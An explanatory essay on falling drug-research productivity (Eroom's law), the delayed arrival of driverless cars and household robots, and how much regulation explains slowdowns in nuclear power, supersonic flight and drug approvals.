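Scannell and his colleagues called one cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. When the patent on a good blood-pressure drug expires, other firms sell generic copies, often for about a tenth of the original price. Doctors prescribe the generic first, so a new drug has to beat it. Detecting a small advantage takes a large trial, and as a rule of thumb, halving the advantage quadruples the number of patients needed. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies have moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed, so the average project has become harder even if no single disease has. This part of Eroom's law is a by-product of success, since patients still have the old drugs.

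Regulators also became more cautious. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Officials added more requirements after later scandals and rarely removed them. In Pablo Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says he would now rename this cause, because regulators mostly reflect what society expects. Few people would want to go back to the 1950s, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material". The 1962 law can't explain the trend alone, since costs were already rising before it and kept rising for nearly fifty years afterwards.

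Drug companies could afford to respond to problems by spending more money and hiring more staff. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but research spending is now larger than profits. Returns on research were unusually high until about 2000, and Scannell thinks they have recently been lower than what investors could expect to earn elsewhere.

High drug prices also attract research spending. By 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, even though few major fields of drug development have higher failure rates. A firm that expects $5 billion from a successful drug will accept worse odds than one that expects $500 million. Some of the rise in costs that Eroom's law describes therefore probably came from new drugs becoming more valuable, not harder to find.

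Scannell has since studied the last cause more than the others. Laboratory tools have improved enormously, yet drug candidates are more likely to fail in trials today than in the 1970s. The number of drug-like molecules that a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s.

Scannell blames the rising costs on the loss of slow tests that resembled a patient. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black developed beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, by trying compounds on beating tissue from guinea-pig hearts. His team later tested stomach-acid drugs in live animals, where they could see acid production, drug levels and side effects at once. From the 1980s companies more often chose a single protein and screened huge collections of molecules for the one that bound to it most tightly.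 They might learn only later that this molecule was toxic or that the body couldn't absorb it.

### Why a slightly worse test matters so much

Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) uses a statistical model to estimate how much could have been lost in this trade. It defines a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its scores and the results in people. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means no better than chance. In the model, scores and human results both follow a bell curve.

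Suppose a laboratory scores 1,000 molecules and takes the highest-scoring one into human trials. The top score is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. If the test has a correlation of 0.5 with results in people, the chosen molecule's expected result in people is half that, or 1.62 standard deviations above average. The table shows the effect of switching to faster tests that predict results in people slightly less well.

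| Molecules screened | Correlation with human results | Typical top score | Expected result in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.85 | 1.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 4.38 | 1.32 |

Ten times as much screening doesn't make up for a drop of 0.1 in the correlation. The laboratory would have to screen more than 20,000 molecules to recover the loss. The top score rises slowly as more molecules are screened because extreme molecules are rare, whereas a weaker correlation shrinks the whole advantage in proportion.

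Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern when they calculated the share of chosen candidates that would succeed. Over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation mattered more than a tenfold change in screening, and could sometimes offset a hundredfold change. They point out that many people in drug discovery would regard a change of that size as small or impossible to measure.

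Errors also accumulate when candidates pass through several tests. In one example, a tenth of candidates are good and each of four tests keeps the top-scoring tenth. With correlations of 0.9 throughout, a company screens 22 candidates for every good one it finds. With correlations of 0.3, it screens about 739, and half of those that pass are still bad.

The model shows that a small loss of validity could have cancelled out the gains in speed, but not that it did, because nobody measured the average validity of the industry's tests in 1960 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley present the decline in validity as a hypothesis and suggest a reason for it. Mice with bacterial infections were a good guide to which antibiotics would cure people, so companies found the antibiotics, the patents expired and there was little money left in using the mice. A poor animal model of Alzheimer's doesn't lead to a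 drug that would make it redundant, so researchers go on using it for decades.

There is plenty of evidence that today's tests are weak. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories can't reproduce 75% to 90% of preclinical results from prominent journals. But reproducibility is different from validity, since a result in mice can be reproduced every time and still not hold in people. Scannell also has a professional stake in the argument. He ran a consultancy that assessed disease models before he co-founded a biotech company, Etheros, in 2022.

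Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that drugs were easier to find for diseases with good tests, and people can invent better tests. This improves on the usual explanation that researchers have picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that the usual explanation can be circular, because it adds nothing if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that they cost more to find.

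Companies have weak incentives to check whether a lab test, such as one on a particular type of mouse, predicts how people will respond to a drug. Once a firm publishes early trial results, its rivals learn which biological mechanism it is targeting and can make their own drug without having paid for the test that found it. University scientists build their careers more on exciting discoveries than on this kind of checking.

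### The turn after 2010

Annual approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010. Approvals per dollar have stopped falling after a sixty-year decline, but they have risen little, if at all. Scannell's OECD essay describes a "modest uptick", citing a 2020 analysis by Michael Ringel and colleagues, but he later told Lubroth that the measure had "bumped around flat".

Genetics is the leading explanation. Researchers can now identify patients whose illness comes from the same faulty gene and test drugs on cells or animals with that fault, so the tests better reflect the patients' disease. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* credits this approach with gains in rare diseases, cancer and, more recently, some common diseases. *The endless frontier?* also points to biomarkers, measurable signs such as a mutation in a tumour, which help cancer researchers choose the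 right patients for a drug. But a drug for a narrow group helps fewer people, and Ringel and his colleagues found that the number of eligible patients per new drug had fallen.

The FDA is still approving new drugs at a high rate. Its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 by 11 September, a pace of about 57 a year, compared with 50 in 2024 and slightly fewer in 2025. Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counts 22 approvals in the third quarter, the busiest of the year so far.

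The odds that a drug will be approved show less sign of progress. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of laboratory and computer models of the body. Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug vary widely because researchers used different methods and samples of companies. One widely cited study found a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.34 billion for drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, while another common estimate is about $2.8 billion. Because of these differences in method and sample, the lower figures don't mean that drugs have become cheaper to develop.

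Gordon wrote in 2014 that pharmaceutical research had "reached a brick wall". He pointed to rising costs and to Jan Vijg's evidence that approvals of major drugs were declining. Both were right about the previous decades, but approvals were already rising when Gordon wrote. Each new drug is still expensive to develop, but companies have been getting about twice as many.

### Are approvals the right thing to count?

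The number of approvals is a poor measure of how much new drugs help patients. In September 2026, the FDA approved Pixclara, an imaging agent that helps doctors tell whether a brain tumour has come back. It adds as much to the count as Rasonque, which was approved two weeks earlier for metastatic pancreatic cancer, one of the deadliest cancers.

The FDA's count of new drugs largely misses two of the biggest medical advances of the past decade. It covers only drugs never before sold in the United States and leaves out vaccines, which a different part of the agency handles, so it doesn't include the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Semaglutide, which mimics the gut hormone GLP-1, was counted in 2017 as a diabetes drug, so its approval for obesity in 2021 didn't change the total.

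A better measure would be the years of healthy life that each drug adds. Scannell says nobody can measure this precisely, partly because doctors take years to learn how best to use a new drug, and surgery and diagnosis change in the meantime. Bloom's team used a similar measure, years of life saved per cancer trial, and also found a large fall.

Counting drugs by value rather than by number would improve the recent record, but it would also improve the earlier one, because antibiotics transformed medicine in the 1940s and 1950s and each counted as only one drug. To cancel out Eroom's law, the average new drug would have to be worth about 100 times as much now as it was then, and nobody has shown that it is worth anything close to that.

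The drug industry's profits don't measure its health benefits. *Cancer medicines*, an article on drug companies' turn towards oncology, says that targeted cancer drugs "dramatically reversed" the industry's decline in the 1990s. The drugs rescued many companies' finances, but approvals per dollar kept falling for at least another decade. The article also quotes Scannell, who says firms keep investing despite poor average returns because a few very big drugs make a disproportionate share of the profits, and every company can hope to have the next one. The GLP-1 drugs are a recent example, and he thinks they may have raised returns for the industry as a whole.

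### What AI can change

Early trials of AI-designed drugs show promising results on safety but average results on effectiveness. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the completed trials of molecules discovered with AI. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate of roughly half. In phase 2, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. With only ten trials, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%.

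Scannell's theory predicts roughly this pattern. AI is good at designing molecules that the body can absorb and tolerate, but that doesn't help if the protein they target has little to do with the disease.

The best-known success of AI in drug development is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could easily produce a different result.

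AI will probably help with some of the four causes of Eroom's law more than others. It can do most to improve poor screening, if the data are good. Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI with results from bad disease models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies, some of which he advises, that start from human data and use AI to learn more from it. In his OECD essay, he expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term. AI has improved greatly since then, but his main reason was the shortage of good biological data, which still takes slow laboratory and clinical work to collect.

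AI can do little about competition from old drugs. If it produces many good new ones, their patents will eventually expire, and the next generation will have to compete with even better cheap drugs. AI also doesn't make regulators less cautious, though it could make their requirements cheaper to meet. For example, it can search medical records for people who qualify for a trial. Time spent screening patients is part of the reason cancer trials typically last 30% to 40% longer than other trials, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*.

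Making molecules cheaper to design could worsen overspending, because more companies would bring similar candidates to trial, as has already happened in cancer. Scannell expects much of the money to go to whoever controls the remaining bottlenecks, such as large companies that can run late-stage trials.

Better predictions alone would recover only a small part of the productivity that drug research has lost. Failures account for about 75% of the cost of a new drug. If AI doubled the share of candidates that succeed from 10% to 20%, there would be four failures for each success instead of nine, and the cost per drug would fall by a little over 40%. If AI eliminated failure, the cost would fall to a quarter, which would reverse two doublings, or 18 of the 60 years of Eroom's law. To reduce the cost further, AI would also have to make the successful projects cheaper, including trials that take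 years because patients need time to get better or worse.

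## Why did robots and driverless cars arrive later than forecast?

Robots and driverless cars arrived late mainly because commercial use requires far more reliability than a demonstration does. Most optimists correctly predicted what would be possible but expected it too soon. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in 15 American cities, years later than carmakers had promised. Robots that can do a range of household jobs are still mostly experimental, and even a leading sceptic was too hopeful about some of them.

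### Scoring the forecasts

Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. None of the eighteen that had come due by the end of 2025 had come true, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026).

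Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the technology arrives before that year, so a high score is less impressive than it looks. The table compares some of his forecasts with those of Gordon, Musk and the carmakers. Waymo, which appears in the table, is the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

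| Forecast | Outcome | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing fleets by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | When |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022, and GM shut it down in 2024 | When |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with a safety monitor | When, and how fast they would spread |
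| Musk, 2024: at least 1,000 humanoid robots at work in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Musk said in January 2026 that they were not yet doing significant work | When |
| Musk, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | A month later he cut the target to about 60 | How fast they would spread |
| Gordon, 2014: for decades, robots will replace few workers outside factories and warehouses | Right so far | None yet |
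| Gordon, 2014: driverless cars offer only minor benefits | Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers | What they are worth |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with a free choice of stops before 2032 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by 2024 | When (too pessimistic) |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities | Probably none |
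| Brooks, 2018: a robot that carries parcels from van to hallway, in a laboratory no earlier than 2025 | No convincing demonstration by mid-2026 | None, but only because he gave no latest date |

Brooks's clearest miss is the taxi service that he didn't expect before 2032. He is reluctant to mark his prediction as wrong, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo sometimes drops him some way from his house. But people in San Francisco can hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat and choose where to go, which is close to what he described.

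Brooks's forecast that Waymo would not reach 50 cities by the end of 2027 will probably hold, but his reasoning is already out of date. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year and doubted that it could then grow fivefold in 2027. By October it was in 15 cities, so it now has to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50.

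Gordon's example of an overrated robot was Baxter, a two-armed, $25,000 machine from Rethink Robotics, which Brooks had founded. Baxter could do simple factory jobs as long as it stood in one place. Gordon pointed out that General Motors had introduced industrial robots in 1961, and complained that robots "can think but can't walk, or they can walk but can't think". He has been right that robots would stay in factories and warehouses, but they have improved there. In 2014 he noted that Amazon's warehouse robots could fetch a book but not pack it. Suction grippers can now pick objects out of jumbled piles.

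The flying cars in Thiel's slogan have fallen furthest short of forecasts. Brooks cites a 2022 market report that predicted worldwide revenue of $1.5 billion from electric air taxis in 2025. Actual revenue was zero, and no such service had opened by July 2026. Builders have shown that the aircraft can take off, switch to forward flight and land somewhere else, so this forecast too was wrong about timing.

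### Why hands are harder than chess

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless to us, despite requiring enormous computation, because animals have been evolving these skills for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent, so people are still bad at it and find it hard.

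Moravec's paradox describes what was difficult for machines in 1988, not a permanent limit. Computers have since become good at recognising objects, and robots can walk. Progress in handling objects has been slower. Brooks points out that a four-year-old can open a door with a kind of handle she has never seen before, and that a nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the parcels were light enough.

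Touch is a large part of the difficulty. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them more than they realise. The Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson filmed a volunteer picking up and lighting a match, which took about seven seconds. After he numbed her fingertips, it took about four times as long, although she could still see. Most robots rely on cameras and have very little sense of touch.

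A driverless car doesn't have this problem because it is meant to avoid touching things. It also has only steering, an engine and brakes to control, whereas a humanoid robot has around 80 joints, by Brooks's estimate, and can fall over.

Robots also have far less training data than language models. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. Robots need recordings that pair video with their exact motor movements, and the largest such collection at the time held about one year's worth. People had made much of this kind of data by remotely steering robots through the same task repeatedly, such as folding a towel.

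Other sources of training data also have limits. Engineers can train a robot in simulation to walk or do a backflip, but simulations model friction and the bending of soft objects poorly, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet work out precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

Goldberg, who teaches robotics at Berkeley, jokes that at the current rate of data collection, a general-purpose robot will be ready in 100,000 years. The calculation assumes that robots need as much data as language models and that people will never collect it faster. If companies started from today's rate and doubled the amount they collected every year, they would pass 100,000 years' worth in 17 years.

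His solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. Cars have collected far more. Waymo's cars had driven 300 million miles without a human driver by October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 1,700 years of driving, which helps explain why driverless taxis came before household robots.

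### What each extra nine buys

Suppose a taxi trip involves 1,000 decisions, such as when to merge or whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. If the car gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of a trip without any error is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

*0.999^1,000 = 0.37*

So the car makes at least one mistake on 63% of its trips. The table shows what happens as engineers add nines to the car's reliability, for a company that provides 400,000 rides a week, as Waymo did in early 2026.

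| Right at each decision | Trips without an error | Trips with an error each week |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Nearly all 400,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 253,000 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 38,000 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 4,000 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 400 |

A demonstration requires far less reliability than everyday driving. On a short, familiar route with 50 decisions, a car that makes each decision correctly 99.9% of the time will finish without an error on about 95% of attempts. An executive who watches the car drive itself could easily conclude that the remaining work is minor.

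Each additional nine of reliability is harder to achieve than the last because the remaining errors are harder to find. If a company's test cars make 1,000 trips a day, engineers working on the third nine see hundreds of flawed trips a day. At 99.9999% they see about one a day, and to add another nine they have to study errors that occur once every ten days.

Those rare errors also have little in common. Brooks once stood in the road outside his house to stop an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out of it. A human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

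Most errors don't cause a crash, since a car can stop and ask for help. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At least 96% of rides therefore needed no such help, which in the simple model above means getting about 99.996% of decisions right. Staff helped a stopped car once every 206 miles, whereas Brooks had repeated a common belief that cars needed help every few miles. The official figure may leave out questions that staff answer while a car is still moving.

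However, real errors aren't independent, so many cars in a fleet can fail at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A taxi firm with human drivers wouldn't have this staffing problem, because every car has its own driver.

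Proving that a driverless car is safe takes even longer than making it safe, because road deaths are rare per mile driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

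Driverless cars took 25 years to get from steering themselves for most of one long trip to providing a small commercial service. A German car drove itself on a motorway near Munich in the 1980s. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its passengers worked the pedals. Driverless cars completed a course with traffic in a 2007 contest run by the American military's research agency, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.

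### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total. By late October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone it provided about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

Tesla is far behind. In July, Brooks wrote that its robotaxis still had an employee on board or following in another car. Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller service in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas.

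The best evidence on safety is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, which Waymo's own researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, even over 300 million miles. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so only three or four deaths would be expected over that distance at the human rate.

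This safety record is the best argument against Gordon's low opinion of driverless cars. He reasoned that commuters would still have to sit in the car and would gain only the chance to read their email, and that lorry drivers would be harder to replace than people thought because they also load and deliver. He contrasted these small gains with the tenfold fall in deaths per mile since 1950. But if driverless cars reduced deaths by the same proportion as Waymo has reduced serious crashes, the rate would fall almost sevenfold again. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. Gordon was also thinking of private cars, whereas a driverless taxi saves the driver's wage.

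It is unclear whether removing the driver saves enough money to make Waymo profitable. The company pays remote staff, cleaners and gig workers, who can earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

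Driverless cars have also had setbacks. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began returning them at the end of July. In November it restricted freeway driving again after a ban in California, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

The driverless fleet is still tiny, at a little over 3,600 cars, or about one in every 70,000 on American roads, according to Bloomberg estimates repeated in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that forecasters confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment, and that a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. His examples, such as household electricity and container shipping, support him, but he chose them himself,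 so they may not be representative. He admits that he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which grew by an average of 38% a year for eight years.

Nobody knows how fast Waymo's fleet will grow, and the time it would take to reach 1% of American cars depends heavily on the rate. If the fleet grew as fast as Falcon 9 launches did, it would take about 20 years. At 50% a year, the recent growth rate of Waymo's rides in California, it would take 16 years. If the fleet tripled every year, as rides did in 2025, it would take six years.

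### Robots in late 2026

Robots have spread steadily in factories, where Gordon expected them to stay. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China installed more than half of them, while installations in the United States fell.

Humanoid robots have done much less work, despite attracting much more attention. One of the most established is Digit, made by Agility Robotics, which began moving plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia in 2024 and had moved 100,000 by November 2025. That refutes Brooks's claim that humanoids have shown no practical work, but Digit averaged only about 200 crates a day, which a person could move in a couple of hours. Industry leaders are cautious. In December 2025 Agility's chief technology officer told the Wall Street Journal that the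 company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

Homes are harder for robots than warehouses because no two are alike. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. This was progress, since earlier robots had usually needed training in the room where they would work. But the robots moved on wheels, so they couldn't climb stairs, and they often made mistakes. Brooks says no laboratory has yet shown a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home with even a single step. He dismisses many humanoid videos as theatre, filmed on sets with wide, clear walkways. Similarly, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, expected home humanoids to be "all demo and very little product" that year.

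Safety is a separate obstacle that better AI alone won't remove. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but these are too weak to help an elderly person out of bed, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a robot at home.

Brooks predicts that robot hands will remain "pathetic" next to human ones beyond 2036. He has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he underestimated Waymo. He argues convincingly that today's training methods neglect touch, but that doesn't show that nobody will find better methods within ten years. His view that humanoids will spread slowly is better supported. The head of one humanoid company expects them to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million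 robots. Manufacturers would have to deliver more than three million a year from 2027, six times the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2024.

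## How much do regulation and risk aversion explain?

Regulation explains much of the slowdown in a few industries, especially American nuclear power, but probably only a small part of the slowdown in productivity growth across the economy. There is some evidence that science funders have become too cautious, though nobody has shown that this slowed technology much.

### Bits and atoms

Thiel often frames the argument as a contrast between bits and atoms. In 1990 anyone could start a software company without asking permission, and computing advanced quickly. Anyone who wanted to sell a drug, a reactor or an aircraft, or build a block of flats, needed official approval first, and progress in those fields slowed.

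J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, made the argument in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He pointed out that American energy use per person rose for generations, then stopped rising in the 1970s. He checked the forecasts of mid-century science-fiction writers and found that the inventions that never arrived mostly needed a lot of energy. He blames regulators, liability lawyers and an environmental movement that came to see energy use itself as harmful.

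The simplest way rules hold back a technology is by delaying it. Suppose a utility borrows at 10% to build a $5 billion power station. If it spends the money evenly over five years, it owes about $6.4 billion on opening day. If reviews and redesigns stretch the same spending over ten years, it owes about $8.4 billion. Firms must also pay for tests, paperwork and specialist staff. These costs weigh most on small newcomers, which have fewer sales to spread them over.

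Lawsuits can have a similar effect. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Makers blamed liability claims, some of them over planes that were decades old. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, started again. By 2000 deliveries had tripled but were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. So liability hurt the industry, but it was unlikely to have been the only cause of the collapse.

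Officials also have lopsided incentives. One who approves a dangerous drug can expect a public inquiry, but if she delays a good one, the patients who die in the meantime seldom learn that it could have saved them. Officials are more likely to be honored for blocking a bad drug than for approving a good one quickly. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept thalidomide off the American market.

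These effects are all real, but comparing bits with atoms can't show how large they are, because software differs from reactors in many other ways. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and engineers can fix it after release. Furniture and shoes are also made of atoms, and they have changed little since 1970 despite light regulation. Comparing the same technology under different rules is more informative.

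### Nuclear power

Thiel told The Harvard Salient that American regulators have approved "basically no" reactor designs in almost 50 years, and that a reactor can take 15 years to build instead of two. He exaggerates on both points. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has certified several designs since 1997, and even Japan's fastest builders needed more than three years. But American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and the end of the century. The only two they have started and finished since then, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, two and a half times the original estimate.

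Other countries did better. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published inflation-adjusted construction costs, excluding interest, for reactors in seven countries. The table shows how costs changed over each building programme.

| Reactors | Change in construction cost |
|---|---|
| United States, begun 1967–1972 and finished before 1979 | Up 187% |
| United States, begun 1968–1978 and finished later | Up 50% to 200% |
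| France, begun 1971–1991 | Up 50% to 100% |
| South Korea, domestic designs, begun 1989–2008 | Down 13% |

France and South Korea both developed their reactors from American designs, so physics can't explain the difference. Safety rules might, but so might the way reactors were ordered. France had a single state-owned utility that ordered a few standard designs dozens of times, while dozens of American utilities each ordered their own variations. The Korean figures come from the industry, and in 2012 investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

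The timing doesn't fit Thiel's own explanation, which is that the NRC's real purpose was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons after India tested a bomb in 1974. Costs were already soaring for reactors that American utilities had begun by 1972. The NRC's predecessor was tightening safety rules in those years, which better fits the ordinary complaint that safety regulation raised costs.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed study of the causes, found that American costs rose even when utilities kept building the same design. In three of the four standard designs it examined, the first plant was the cheapest. For one common type, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A 1988 government cost report suggests that these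 costs rose because rules changed during construction, so engineers had to redesign parts and crews had to redo finished work, while managers were busy with inspections and morale sank.

Eash-Gates and his colleagues could estimate how much safety rules added to the cost of only one part of the plant, the containment building, which is the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work, another 30% to changes in design and working methods, and about 40% to other falls in workers' productivity, such as when crews waited for tools. If the cost rose from $100 million to $220 million, it would have reached $184 million without the interruptions.

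The 30% estimate is for the containment building, whose direct costs were only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, so it doesn't measure regulation's share of the rise in nuclear costs overall. It also leaves out rules that affected costs through design changes. In the newest design, engineers made the steel shell five times as thick as part of a system that cools the reactor without operators. Eash-Gates and colleagues count that change as research and development, although safety was one of its aims. The share for all safety requirements could be well above 30%.

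They also found that the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour at reactor sites dropped abruptly between 1979 and 1980. This supports the critics of regulation, because the NRC tightened its rules at that time, just after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But utilities also had much less reason to build, because American electricity use, which had grown by about 7% a year before 1973, grew less than half as fast afterwards. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes recent overruns in the United States, France and Finland to a mixture of heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

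### Supersonic flight

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, because the shock waves reach the ground as a loud boom. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal to replace the ban, explains that researchers in 1973 couldn't agree on how loud a boom people should have to accept. The agency therefore banned supersonic flight instead of setting a noise limit. The drawback was that a company that designed a quieter supersonic airliner still couldn't fly it commercially over land.

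President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban in June 2025. The agency missed his December deadline and published its proposal in July 2026. Under the proposed rule, an aircraft could break the sound barrier over land if its boom raised air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that in March the House passed a bill requiring similar changes, and that in July a Senate committee approved its own version.

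Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot, so it would still be illegal over land. Pilots could meet the limit by flying only a little faster than sound at high altitude, where the boom can bend upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated this with a small test plane in 2025. It hopes to carry passengers across the United States up to 50% faster than today's airliners. That would be useful, but still slower than Concorde, which flew more than twice as fast as an ordinary jet.

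Concorde would probably have failed even without the ban. Pan Am turned it down in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its rule, although the agency had proposed the ban in 1970, so airlines could expect it. According to Time magazine, Pan Am calculated that Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The price of oil then quadrupled. The makers had hoped to sell more than 100 aircraft, but only 14 entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. Those airlines could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, one of the best markets for expensive tickets, and still didn't want more. The Soviet Union allowed its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, to fly over land, but withdrew it from passenger service in 1978 after 55 flights.

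The ban may have done more damage to Concorde's potential successors than to Concorde itself. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, was a commercial failure too, and much better jets replaced it within a few years. A company considering a successor to Concorde knew it couldn't sell fast flights from New York to Los Angeles, so it had fewer routes on which to recover development costs.

### The drug law of 1962

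Since 1938 American drug companies had needed to show that their products were safe, and the 1962 law also made them prove to the FDA that the products worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs, he predicted that the number would hardly have changed without the law, so he blamed the law for nearly all of the fall. He concluded that patients lost more from drugs that never appeared than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

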